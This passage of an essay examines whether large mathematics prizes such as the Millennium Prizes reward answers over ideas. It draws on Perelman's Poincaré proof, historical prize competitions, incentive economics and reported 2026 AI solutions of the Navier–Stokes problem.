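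This remedy could fail in two ways. Some singularities might be too complicated to cut out. Singularities might also occur faster and faster, for example one after a second, the next half a second later, the next a quarter of a second after that, and so on. Infinitely many would then occur within two seconds, and nobody could continue the flow past that moment. These difficulties had stalled Hamilton's programme.

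Perelman overcame both. He found a quantity he called entropy, calculated from the shape of the whole space, which can only increase as the flow runs. This rules out many imaginable singularities. Using a related local quantity, he showed that only a few kinds remain, all with simple models, so he could cut them out. He also proved that the cuts can't pile up in the way just described. In his third paper he showed that if every loop in the original space shrinks to a point, all the pieces vanish after a finite time. Because the pieces are of known types, undoing the cuts shows that the original space was a sphere.

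### Seven years from preprint to prize

Perelman posted the first of his three papers online in November 2002 and never submitted any of them to a journal. The papers were brief, and earlier mathematicians had published many wrong proofs of the Poincaré conjecture, so people were cautious. In the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Annual Report 2010*, its president James Carlson describes how a handful of mathematicians put aside their own research for a year or more to go through the proof line by line. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott began posting detailed notes on it in May 2003, and John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book about it.

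The institute helped pay for this effort to understand the proof, separately from the prize for producing it. It supported part of Kleiner and Lott's notes and the writing of Morgan and Tian's book, and it held a workshop in 2004 and a summer school in 2005.

The rules required a refereed publication, but the proof had not appeared in a journal. Morgan and Tian's book, which the institute had five experts referee, met the requirement when it came out in August 2007. After the two-year wait, a committee of Simon Donaldson, David Gabai, Mikhail Gromov, Terence Tao and Andrew Wiles considered the proof, and the institute announced the award on 18 March 2010.

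So the refereed publication was other people's explanation of the proof. In this one case, the rules unintentionally made a readable account a practical requirement for the prize.

### Who deserved the credit?

A dispute about credit had already begun in 2006, when Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published a paper whose title referred to "a complete proof" of the Poincaré and geometrization conjectures. Many mathematicians felt this slighted Perelman. The paper also used an argument from Kleiner and Lott's notes without crediting them. Cao and Zhu called this an oversight and apologised, and in December they posted a version with a new title that credited the proof to Hamilton and Perelman.

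Deciding what Hamilton deserved was harder. According to the EMS Newsletter (2010), published by the European Mathematical Society, the institute had asked its committee to consider who deserved credit for the proof as well as whether it was correct. The press release calls Hamilton the driving force behind the theory of Ricci flow, but the prize went to Perelman alone, "for resolution of the Poincaré conjecture", and the one-sentence citation does not mention Hamilton.

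Perelman refused the money that summer without giving Carlson a reason. According to CBS News, he told the Russian news agency Interfax that he considered his contribution no greater than Hamilton's and that he found the decisions of the organised mathematical community "unjust".

Perelman had a point, because Hamilton had created the method, proved the first important case and supplied several of the tools Perelman needed. But Hamilton's programme was stuck, and as late as 2000 it was unclear whether the conjecture was true. Perelman was the obvious winner if the prize is for answering the question, though Hamilton had a strong claim to a share if it is for the ideas that made an answer possible. The institute could have recognised both contributions by dividing the prize, which would have better fitted its own account of the proof.

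The Fields Medal had already rewarded Perelman's ideas in 2006. The citation, quoted in the Mathematical Association of America's news item *Perelman Awarded $1 Million Prize for Proving Poincaré Conjecture* (2010), praises his "revolutionary insights" into Ricci flow and does not mention the conjecture. Earlier Fields Medals had gone to Thurston, to Stephen Smale, who proved a version of the conjecture for spaces of five or more dimensions, and to Michael Freedman, who did the same for four. None of the three would have won a Millennium Prize, had it existed then.

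After Perelman refused the prize money, the institute used it to fund the Poincaré Chair, a fellowship in Paris for mathematicians early in their careers. The fellows have no teaching duties and don't have to solve any particular problem.

### What came out of the proof

Perelman's work did much more than settle the Poincaré conjecture. The geometrization theorem provides a framework for studying all three-dimensional spaces. Many of these spaces are hyperbolic, meaning they have constant negative curvature, and each finite one has a definite volume. Ian Agol and Nathan Dunfield used Perelman's results on Ricci flow to study hyperbolic spaces. Gabai, Robert Meyerhoff and Peter Milley then built on this work to identify the smallest by volume that has no edge and no mirror-reversing loops. This is the Weeks manifold, and people had been working towards the result for over 30 years. Tian and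 others have extended Perelman's ideas to four dimensions, and a French group found another way to prove the last step of geometrization.

Mathematicians had also learned a great deal from failed attempts to prove the Poincaré conjecture, and Carlson remarks that the search "brought rich rewards long before the final prize was in hand". J. H. C. Whitehead published a proof in 1934 and withdrew it a year later, but his mistake led him to a strange infinite space from which topologists learned what to watch out for.

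The Millennium Prize can't have prompted Perelman's interest in the problem. According to the report, he had worked on it quietly for seven years before announcing his solution, so he must have begun before the institute existed. The prize may have encouraged other people to check the proof, and the institute certainly helped them do it.

### King Oscar's prize

King Oscar II of Sweden marked his sixtieth birthday, in January 1889, with a mathematics prize, as Jeremy Gray recounts in his essay in Carlson and colleagues. The Swedish mathematician Gösta Mittag-Leffler organised the competition and judged it with Karl Weierstrass and Charles Hermite. They set four topics but reserved the right to reward any valuable entry on the theory of functions if nobody gave an adequate answer.

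One topic was the motion of bodies that attract one another by gravity. Newton had solved this for two bodies. The judges wanted an infinite series that would give the positions of any number of bodies at any time. Poincaré didn't find one. He concentrated on three bodies, especially the case in which one is too light to affect the others, like a speck of dust near a planet and its moon. The judges gave him the prize anyway, a gold medal and 2,500 kroner, which was over a third of Mittag-Leffler's annual salary.

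While the paper was at the printer's, Mittag-Leffler's assistant Edvard Phragmén asked about some passages he couldn't follow. In answering, Poincaré realised that he had made a serious mistake. Mittag-Leffler stopped the printing and had every copy destroyed. Poincaré then had to pay for the printing, which cost more than he had won.

Poincaré's mistake concerned orbits that repeat. If we mark the light body's position once per cycle, its path becomes a series of dots on a page, and a repeating orbit becomes a single dot. The starting points that lead the body gradually towards this orbit form a curve through the dot. The points on paths that came from the orbit in the distant past form a second curve. Poincaré had believed that the two curves join into a closed loop. Nearby motions could not cross such a loop, which would keep the system stable.

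In fact the curves can cross each other. A body at a crossing point came from the repeating orbit and will return to it. One cycle later the body has moved to a new dot, but it still came from that orbit and will still return to it, so the new dot must be a crossing point too. The same goes for every later cycle, so if the curves cross once, they cross infinitely often. They therefore have to fold back and forth in an extremely complicated pattern, now called a homoclinic tangle. Two bodies that start almost together in the tangle can soon follow quite different paths. This discovery was an early step towards the mathematical theory of chaos.

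In 1912, Karl Sundman published a series solution for three bodies that works for nearly all starting conditions, but it converges too slowly to be useful for calculating orbits and reveals little about how the bodies move. Mathematicians learned far more from Poincaré's work, but if the king had offered his prize for the three-body question on the Clay Institute's terms, Sundman would have won it and Poincaré would have got nothing.

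The king's judges were right to reward Poincaré, but their methods had obvious faults. Mittag-Leffler sent him questions during the competition and let him add to his entry, which outraged Weierstrass. The judges also missed the error before they announced the winner. Under the Clay rules, other mathematicians would have had at least two years to find it.

### What earlier juries could reward

The academies of Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg had run prize competitions since the eighteenth century. An academy typically announced a topic, allowed 18 months to two years for entries and rewarded the best essay. Leonhard Euler won twelve of these prizes. Since the topics were often broad, a jury could award the prize for a useful method or a partial result.

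Sometimes an academy explicitly asked for understanding. In 1784 the Berlin academy offered a prize for a "clear and precise theory" of infinity in mathematics. Mathematicians routinely got correct answers using infinitely small quantities, but these quantities seemed contradictory, and the academy wanted a theory that would remove the mystery. Simon L'Huillier won, but his essay didn't satisfy the judges, and mathematicians found a better foundation only in the next century.

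A Paris competition of 1892 shows how well a flexible topic could work. Hermite hoped that his friend Thomas Stieltjes would write up a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had claimed seven years before. So Hermite persuaded the academy to ask for progress on counting the primes, to fill gaps in Riemann's paper. Stieltjes never produced his proof, but the young Jacques Hadamard had just developed a new theory of functions without knowing what to use it for. At Hermite's suggestion he looked for applications, found that the theory filled some of Riemann's gaps, and won the prize. The Clay Institute could not have paid him for this work, because the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved.

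Juries could also misjudge the quality of entries. The Paris academy set a question about heat in 1858 and passed over Riemann's entry because the judges thought he hadn't explained clearly enough how he had reached his results. In 1880 it gave Poincaré second place for an essay on differential equations that is now much better known than the winning one. Many other competitions attracted no good entries. Academies began choosing topics on which they knew somebody was already doing excellent work, and most sponsors eventually turned to recognition prizes.

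The earlier prize most like the Millennium Prizes is the one Paul Wolfskehl left in his will for Fermat's Last Theorem. The Göttingen academy published the conditions in 1908, offering 100,000 marks for a proof or, if the theorem turned out to be false, a full description of the exponents for which it holds. Disproving the theorem with a single counterexample would not have been enough. Wiles collected the prize in 1997, by which time German inflation and currency reforms had reduced it to about $37,000. Like Perelman, he gave mathematicians far more than the sponsor had asked for, because he couldn't have reached the answer without new ideas.

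## Do large prizes draw effort towards answers and away from ideas?

A sponsor would like every answer to bring new ideas, as Wiles's did, but economists have shown that paying for one part of a job can make people neglect the rest. A large prize could therefore do harm in theory, but there is much less evidence that one has, because the people who can solve famous problems mostly seem to want something other than money.

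### Credit for coming first

Mathematicians had a reason to hurry towards answers long before million-dollar prizes existed. Under the priority rule, a custom throughout science, credit for a discovery goes to whoever establishes it first. Someone who proves the same theorem a month later usually gets little credit, however well they explain it.

The priority rule encourages people to share finished work, since nobody gets credit for a discovery they keep secret. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe it as an incentive for disclosure. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) defends the rule as a way of distributing effort efficiently among competing research programmes. Someone who joins a crowded project has little chance of finishing first, so they have a reason to try a different approach.

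If you publish an idea that gets you halfway to a proof, a rival may use it to finish before you and take most of the credit. Scientific American lists secrecy among the drawbacks of a winner-takes-all system. An inducement prize adds a financial reason to keep such ideas secret. The Millennium Prizes pay only for a complete solution, so people who contributed earlier ideas get a share only if the Clay Institute chooses to give them one.

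### Paying for the task you can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay for a job when it can measure only some parts of the work. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers a bonus based on their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Teachers who want the bonus will spend more time on basic skills and less on everything else. The bonus can therefore do more harm than good, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

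When the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the formula for the best bonus is

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured task. d is how much time the unmeasured task loses for each extra hour on the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom write d as C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₁₂ is how much work on the measured task adds to the burden of doing more of the unmeasured task, and C₂₂ is how much work on the unmeasured task adds to that same burden. If the measurements are unreliable and workers dislike risk, the best bonus is smaller.

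A mathematics prize has a similar structure. The sponsor can measure whether someone has answered the question, but not how many useful ideas they have given other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour spent on the answer is worth $100 to the sponsor, an hour spent on ideas is worth $80, and each extra hour on the answer takes half an hour away from ideas. The best bonus is 100 − 80 × 0.5, or $60 an hour. If an hour spent on ideas is instead worth $250, the formula gives 100 − 250 × 0.5, or minus $25, so the sponsor should offer no bonus, even though answers are still valuable.

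Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who hires a builder. Anyone can see whether the builder finishes on time, but care and attention to detail are hard to measure, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without them. If the builder can move effort freely between the two tasks, any bonus for punctuality will draw all of it away from careful work. The homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. This is enough because, in their model, people enjoy work up to a point and will do a reasonable amount without a bonus.

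Most professional mathematicians are in a similar position to that builder. Universities pay them a salary, with no million-dollar bonus for proving a theorem, and many would work on mathematics anyway. Under the model, this arrangement seems sensible when ideas are vital and hard to measure. But the model doesn't measure how strongly mathematicians respond to prizes, and if they hardly respond at all, a prize can't do much damage.

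Another remedy is to give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives, and the others into another with weaker ones. The Clay Institute ended up doing something like this for the Poincaré conjecture, by offering a prize for the proof and separately paying people to explain it.

### When the answer requires new ideas

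Two tasks can also help each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, d is negative and the best bonus is larger than B₁. In the first mathematical example, suppose each hour spent on the answer also produces half an hour's worth of useful ideas. The best bonus then rises to 100 + 80 × 0.5, or $140 an hour.

The Millennium Prizes make most sense when a question is so hard that nobody can answer it without new ideas. A prize for the answer then also encourages those ideas, and the sponsor doesn't have to measure insight or even mention it. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, both settled the question and introduced new ideas.

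Computer search can remove this condition when it takes little effort. This is an inference from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which covers employees and contractors, not mathematical prizes or computers. Ronald Graham's question about Pythagorean triples is a small example. A person working by hand would have needed some insight into why the colourings fail, but a computer search answered the question without providing any.

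Machine search doesn't have to draw people away from working on ideas. If computers do the searching while people carry on as before, d is about zero. The prize then still pays for the answer but no longer for ideas as well, and the best bonus in the example falls from $140 to $100.

The loss would be greater if people stopped looking for ideas once a machine had given the answer. The head of department who kept Appel and Haken away from his students feared this would happen with the four colour theorem, and the priority rule gives his fear some support. But Robertson's group and Thomassen's both later found new proofs, so the fear was at least exaggerated for such a famous theorem, though it may be more justified for obscure ones.

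A machine might also find a proof by having new ideas, as the Lean and Mathlib communities believe happened with the Riemann hypothesis. The condition then holds in a sense, since the answer did require ideas. But the sponsor wanted people to have those ideas, and a payment for the answer alone doesn't oblige anyone to extract them from 17 million lines of code.

### Should a team publish its best idea?

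A prize can also affect what mathematicians do with ideas they already have. Suppose a team working on a million-dollar problem has found a key idea but not a full proof. It can publish the idea now or keep it secret while it works on the rest. Here are some invented probabilities for the outcomes.

| Outcome | Idea hidden | Idea published |
|---|---|---|
| The team solves the problem | 20% | 12% |
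| Somebody else solves it | 10% | 38% |
| Nobody solves it | 70% | 50% |

The team's expected winnings are $200,000 (20 per cent of $1 million) if it hides the idea and $120,000 if it publishes. A team that cared only about the prize money would therefore hide the idea.

Publication would be better for the field as a whole, because it raises the chance of a solution from 30 to 50 per cent. If a solution is worth more than $400,000 to other mathematicians, the extra 20 percentage points are worth more to them than the $80,000 the team loses. They would also have the idea, which might help with other problems even if nobody solved this one.

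The sponsor could align the two interests by sharing the prize. Suppose the team receives a fixed share whenever somebody else wins with its idea. Publishing the idea is then at least as profitable as hiding it if the share is at least 8/38 of the prize, or about 21 per cent. The Clay rules allow the institute to reward earlier work in this way but don't require it, and Hamilton received no share of the only prize awarded so far. If the team thinks the institute is only as likely as not to share the money, the share has to be about 42 per cent to make publishing as profitable as hiding.

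A smaller prize gives a team less reason to hide its idea. If the prize is $100,000 and the chances are the same, the team gains only $8,000 by hiding it. A good publication could easily be worth more than that to a young mathematician looking for a job. Even with a million-dollar prize, the credit for a widely used idea might be worth more over a career than the $80,000 gained by hiding it, especially if a rival could discover the same idea next month.

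Josh Chafetz raised the same worry about the real Clay prizes. He feared that mathematicians would hold back intermediate results in case someone else used them to complete the proof. Sachs replied in *Prime numbers and prize money* that any sane mathematician within reach of the Riemann hypothesis would have gone into hiding anyway, for the glory. Wiles's example supports this reply. He worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years and told almost nobody, although inflation had made the Wolfskehl prize much less valuable.

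Wiles's case shows that a mathematician may work in secret without a million-dollar prize, but such a prize could still make secrecy more common. The money will matter most to people who are undecided about sharing their ideas, and there is no good way to count the ideas they keep to themselves.

*Prepublication disclosure of scientific results* (2018), a survey of 7,103 researchers in nine fields, found that in seven of the fields most researchers disclose results before publication rather than keep them secret. They do so to get feedback and credit and to attract collaborators, and some hope to deter others from working on exactly the same problem. But some also leave out crucial results when they speak in public, as the imaginary team would.

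### Did the million dollars attract anyone?

The Russian mathematician Anatoly Vershik thought from the beginning that the Clay prizes were a mistake. Vershik (2007), in *What Is Good for Mathematics?*, recalls asking his friend Arthur Jaffe what they were for. He thought that mathematicians already working on the Riemann hypothesis needed no encouragement, and that non-experts had no chance of solving it.

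As Vershik tells it, Jaffe replied, "You understand nothing about the American way of life." He argued that parents who saw that mathematics could earn someone a million dollars would stop pushing their children towards medicine or law. Rich people would also be more willing to give money to mathematics, which badly needed it. The answer partly convinced Vershik at the time.

By January 2007 Vershik had changed his mind back. The number of people working on the Poincaré conjecture had not risen after the announcement, he wrote, and the same was probably true of the other six problems. Perelman had started work on it long before the prize existed. Vershik also doubted that the prize would bring young people into mathematics. Teenagers who love the subject don't need a prize, and those who mainly want a comfortable life need something more dependable than a reward for solving an almost impossible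 problem.

Vershik had no figures, but he was well placed to know what specialists were doing. Jaffe's reply is about parents and donors, not the people who might solve the problems, so both could be right. To test Jaffe's claim, we would need to know how many students or donations the prizes brought in, and neither of them offered an estimate.

Vershik also complained that the prizes support the popular belief that mathematicians only solve specific problems, when discovering new areas, finding connections and posing new questions are just as important and difficult. A Russian journalist once asked him whether you had to solve all seven problems to get the million dollars. After Perelman declined the Fields Medal in 2006, most Russian commentary was about why he had refused the million dollars, although nobody had offered it to him yet.

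Some of that attention would have come anyway, since few people turn down the most famous award in their subject. Vershik points out that Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem caused less commotion, but Wiles accepted his honours. Vershik also suspected that some mathematicians who disputed the credit for Perelman's proof wanted a share of the money. He may have been right about some of them, but the priority rule has always produced such quarrels, even when no prize money was involved, as in Newton and Leibniz's dispute over the invention of calculus.

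Vershik's two main complaints also support different conclusions. If the money attracts no serious mathematicians, it can't be drawing them away from ideas. The harm would instead come from giving students, journalists and donors a false picture of the subject, which would affect the kinds of mathematics they support. He thought there should be more prizes, and had no objection to Erdős offering a few dollars or bottles of beer for solving a problem. He objected to offering enormous sums in advance for answers to a few questions.

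### The wrong people

The prizes attracted amateurs. Ten months after the announcement, Appell (2001) reported in *Million-Dollar Contest Creates a Million Headaches* that Jaffe's institute had received proposed solutions from "probably 600 or more people". That is about two a day. Jaffe said almost none of them were serious.

Since the institute accepts only published solutions, much of the burden of handling crank papers fell on journals, whose editors are often professors working in their spare time. David Goss, who edited the *Journal of Number Theory*, said he was at times getting almost as many crank papers as legitimate ones. He had recently rejected a one-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The *Annals of Mathematics* also reported an increase in crank papers. Amateurs preferred problems that looked solvable in a few lines of numbers, and the more complicated-looking Navier–Stokes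 equations seemed to scare them off.

The Wolfskehl prize had caused the same trouble almost a century earlier. The Göttingen academy registered 621 attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in the first year. Edmund Landau, a number theorist there, had cards printed that thanked the sender and left blanks for the page and line of the first mistake. He gave the manuscripts to his students and had them fill in the cards.

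Few of these authors could have contributed important ideas to mathematics if they had spent their time differently. The main harm was to editors and other experts, who lost time for mathematics by reading false proofs. This was a nuisance, but it hardly changed the direction of research.

The professionals Appell spoke to agreed with Vershik about motives. Daniel Bump, a number theorist at Stanford who worked on the Riemann hypothesis, said that no serious mathematician needs a monetary prize to work on one of these problems. He suggested that the money might do more good supporting research in the same areas. People don't always know their own motives, and few professors would tell a reporter that they worked for the money. But Bump's claim fits Perelman, who turned the prize down.

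### Do rewards change what researchers work on?

Vershik and Appell wrote about inducement prizes, but neither had systematic data. Economists and others have collected plenty of data on other kinds of reward, which can at least show whether researchers change direction when rewards change.

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 recognition prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and linked the winners to 11,539 topics they were known for. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for ten years but whose researchers had won no prize. Ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics were producing 40 per cent more papers than the matched ones and attracting 37 per cent more newcomers. Nearly half of these newcomers were publishing for the first time.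 Growth was greater when the prize came with money.

This suggests that scientists follow prizes, but Jin and colleagues do not claim that the prizes caused the growth. A good jury may recognise a topic that is about to grow anyway. In a smaller sample of topics with American government health funding, they found that differences in funding did not explain the growth. Some of the gap may also come from scientists leaving the matched topics for the prizewinning ones, in which case total research would have grown by much less than 40 per cent.

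These results are hard to apply to the Millennium Prizes because recognition prizes and inducement prizes could easily have opposite effects on newcomers. A recognition prize shows that a topic has just produced something good and may have more to find. An inducement prize, such as a Millennium Prize, is offered for a question that nobody has yet been able to answer, which may put off a young researcher who needs to publish soon.

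*Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) examines what happens to mathematicians after they win a recognition prize. It compares 47 winners of the Fields Medal with 43 contenders, who had won other major prizes and whose early work was widely cited. The comparison is reasonable because luck plays a part in who gets the medal. Only two to four people can win it every four years, and they have to be under 40. Oded Schramm, for example, missed a chance at the 2002 medals because he was born three weeks too early.

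The medallists and the contenders published at about the same rate until the medal was awarded. Afterwards, the medallists' output fell by about 24 per cent relative to the contenders'. The medallists also took on slightly fewer students, and their papers were cited less. On these figures, the medal seems to have discouraged the further achievement that John Charles Fields intended it to encourage.

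But the medallists were also exploring new fields. Borjas and Doran divided mathematics into 73 fields and counted how often mathematicians published far outside the ones they were known for. Before the medal, medallists and contenders each did this in about 5 per cent of their papers. Afterwards the figure rose to 25 per cent for the medallists but only 10 per cent for the contenders. David Mumford, for example, moved from pure geometry to the mathematics of vision.

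A paper in an unfamiliar field took about 0.2 years longer to prepare, and the medal led to roughly 0.6 more such papers a year. The extra preparation therefore took up about 0.12 years per year, or 12 per cent of the medallists' time. That is about half of the fall in their output, so at least part of the fall came from the time needed to try something new. Whether mathematics gained or lost overall depends on the value of the new work, which paper counts don't measure.

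The study is about people who have already won, so it has no direct bearing on inducement prizes. But it suggests that ambitious mathematicians stay close to their specialities while competing for recognition. Even the contenders explored twice as much once they were too old for the medal. They were also older and more secure by then, so the end of the competition may not have been the reason.

If competition does keep people close to what they know, longer and more secure funding might help them explore. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested this in the life sciences by comparing two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports scientists for long periods, tolerates early failures and lets them change direction. The usual grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) last three to five years, have more specific aims and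 stop at once if the NIH doesn't renew them.

According to MIT News, Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists who received HHMI support between 1993 and 1995. They compared this group with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers, and with 92 who held a special NIH grant for highly promising projects. Until 2006, they counted the scientists' papers that were among the most cited in their field and checked how often the scientists began using new keywords. They found that the HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into more novel lines of research.

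The HHMI may simply be good at choosing creative people, although the researchers adjusted for differences in their earlier careers. The study is also about grants rather than prizes, and about biologists, who need laboratories, unlike most mathematicians. Even so, it is the best evidence here for Bump's suggestion. A sponsor who mainly wants new ideas may do better to support good people for a long time than to offer a prize for a particular result.

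### What does racing do to the work?

An inducement prize makes it more valuable to finish first, so evidence from scientific races without prizes is also relevant. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. These scientists put their results in a public database that contains objective measures of quality, such as the finest detail the data can show. This is unusual, because in most fields it is hard to separate the quality of the work from the importance of the topic.

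Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often people would cite its structure, based on facts that researchers would have known at the start. Proteins near the top of the range were 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom. Scientists finished the structures of these promising proteins more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

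The structures of promising proteins might have been lower in quality simply because those proteins were harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to cover a wide range of proteins. These groups had less reason to race, and only about 20 per cent of their structures ever appeared in journals, compared with over 80 per cent of everyone else's. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker in these groups' work, as we would expect if racing was partly to blame. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein asked researchers in several fields to consider projects that were randomly described as more or less competitive. The researchers planned to work faster and do fewer checks when they expected more competition.

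Later teams usually made up for the poor quality, but they had to run new experiments at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take more time.

Rushing affects proofs differently from protein structures, because a fatal mistake invalidates a proof. The Clay Institute's two-year wait gives people time to find such mistakes, and Lean makes it even harder to win a race with an incorrect proof. But a mathematician in a hurry can save time by leaving out motivation, examples and any account of how the method might work elsewhere. Neither Lean nor the prize rules require these. So if racing lowers quality in mathematics, it will probably harm the explanation of a theorem more than its correctness.

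The priority rule can draw people towards answers even without a large prize. Thurston's dense early papers on foliations are some evidence of this. None of these studies measures how much a million dollars adds, so that question remains open.

### Are AI companies easier to steer?

A list of famous problems can influence people who don't care about the money. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, written shortly before the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, describes how mathematicians make their own work sound more important by counting how few steps separate it from one of the million-dollar Millennium problems. Some may choose their topics for this reason, while others are probably describing work they would have done anyway.

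The research on fluids leading up to the solution involved more than looking for an answer. In September 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and his collaborators, working with Google DeepMind, reported signs of a blowup in a computer simulation of a frictionless fluid inside a cylinder. In February 2026 Vlad Vicol and two others proved that almost any blowup with the symmetry used in such simulations would disappear once friction was added. The following month Steve Shkoller posted a proof of a blowup without friction. He had imagined its constantly changing shape while lying injured on a couch and thinking about surfing.

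The Clay Institute pays nothing for this work, because none of it answers the official question. Yet the question brought these people to the same subject, where they learned which approaches might work and why others would not. This supports the founders' hope that a hard enough problem attracts ideas as well as attempts at an answer. Much of the work might have happened without the prize, since mathematicians were studying these equations long before 2000.

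AI companies probably respond more strongly than mathematicians to a famous list of problems. A million dollars means little to them, but customers and investors who have never heard of Ricci flow will notice that a system has solved a Millennium problem. A company can also move its system to a new problem in a day, whereas a number theorist who wants to work on fluids may need years to learn the subject. And a precisely stated question suits a machine, especially if Lean can check the answer.

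The companies' work in 2026 fits this picture. OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic settled two of the six remaining Millennium problems within about three months. Anthropic also had its systems write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although mathematicians had known for three decades that it was true. The theorem's fame must have been part of the attraction, along with the challenge of such a long formalisation.

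On the other hand, OpenAI's 722 papers in October can't all have been about famous problems, because there aren't that many. The companies may care less about whether a problem is famous than whether somebody has already stated it clearly. Working on such problems would still leave out much of what Vershik wanted people to value, such as finding new areas of mathematics and deciding what to ask.

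A proper comparison with mathematicians would need a record of every problem the companies' systems tried, including the failures, and of what the companies chose not to try. Mathematicians feel the same attractions, as Wiles's seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem show. But Wiles had to understand elliptic curves and modular forms to reach his answer, and he could then explain them to others. A company can get most of the publicity as soon as experts confirm the result, so it has less reason to pay for an explanation.

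## What did the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem teach mathematicians?

Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), the official description of the problem, ends by saying that solving it will probably take "deep, new ideas". On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved it in 88 hours. At first, mathematicians learned little from the proof beyond its conclusion. By the end of November they had learned considerably more, because some had rewritten the proof and others had found new ones. Several of the main ideas came from two mathematicians in Spain who had been developing them for years.

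### The infinite cascade

Proving a blowup requires a flow that grows more violent without limit, and such flows are hard to write down. Most researchers looked for them in computer simulations. In a 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to construct them without a computer. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, build a flow from infinitely many layers, each finer than the last. Martínez-Zoroa calls this an "infinite cascade", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

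*Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) explains the method. An outside force introduces a weak layer of swirling fluid, and the previous layer strengthens it until it can strengthen the next, finer layer. Tao (2026) notes that the fine layers have almost no effect on the coarse ones, so mathematicians can work out one layer at a time.

This can lead to a blowup, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first layer is 1 metre wide, moves at 1 metre a second and takes 1 second to build up. Each later layer has a quarter of the width, half the speed and half the build-up time of the one before. All the layers are in place after 2 seconds, and their speeds add up to only 2 metres a second. But speed divided by width, which measures how sharply the flow changes from place to place, is 1 in the first layer, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, and it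 keeps doubling without limit. A fluid without friction can blow up like this while its speed stays finite, but a fluid with friction can blow up only if its speed becomes infinite.

The weak point of the method was the force. Each layer needs a small, smooth force to introduce it and to absorb errors in the calculation, but infinitely many smooth forces at ever finer scales can add up to a rough one. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, but only with a rough force, and the Clay problem requires a smooth one. Laín-Sanclemente sketches a remedy that adds sublayers to cancel the roughest part of the force, repeats this for the remaining roughness, and uses more and more of these corrections in the later layers.

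### Two announcements in 12 hours

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, spent about a year on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme with help from several companies' AI models. Their breakthrough came on 15 August, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. By 22 August they had checked the proof in Lean. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the pair began rewriting it so that people could follow it.

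OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of events. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a powerful new model for a few days, and they set it to work on all the problems still open. The model ran as a large team of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always flow smoothly, and others tried to prove that smooth flow can break down.

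OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems. About 100 agents worked for around 50 hours and proved a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler proof and passed useful findings between groups. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. The Lean version took another 17 hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computing cost several million dollars.

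Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results just before midnight on 7 September. OpenAI announced its own about 12 hours later.

### How the force stays smooth

It is easy to make the equations blow up if the force can be as wild as you like. The first Navier–Stokes equation can be rearranged as

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

You can therefore choose almost any flow, including one whose speed becomes infinite, and calculate the force that would produce it. That force usually becomes infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow for which the terms on the right become enormous but almost cancel.

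A single number u shows how this can happen. Suppose u grows at the rate u² + f, where f is a push from outside, and let u = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. At time 0.99, u is 100 and is growing at a rate of 10,000. Since u² is also 10,000, f is 0, and the growth comes entirely from u itself. In a fluid, the terms have to balance in three directions at every point, and friction works against the blowup.

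OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and shrinks while it speeds up. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University worked through the proof and rewrote it. Their paper *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) gives formulas for the vortex's size and speed. Each time the remaining time falls by a factor of 10,000, the core of the vortex becomes 100 times narrower, nearly 100 times shorter and slightly more than 100 times faster. The core's volume falls by a factor of about a million, so its kinetic energy, which is proportional to volume times speed squared, falls by a factor of about 100. This is how the speed can become infinite while the energy stays finite, as the Clay problem requires.

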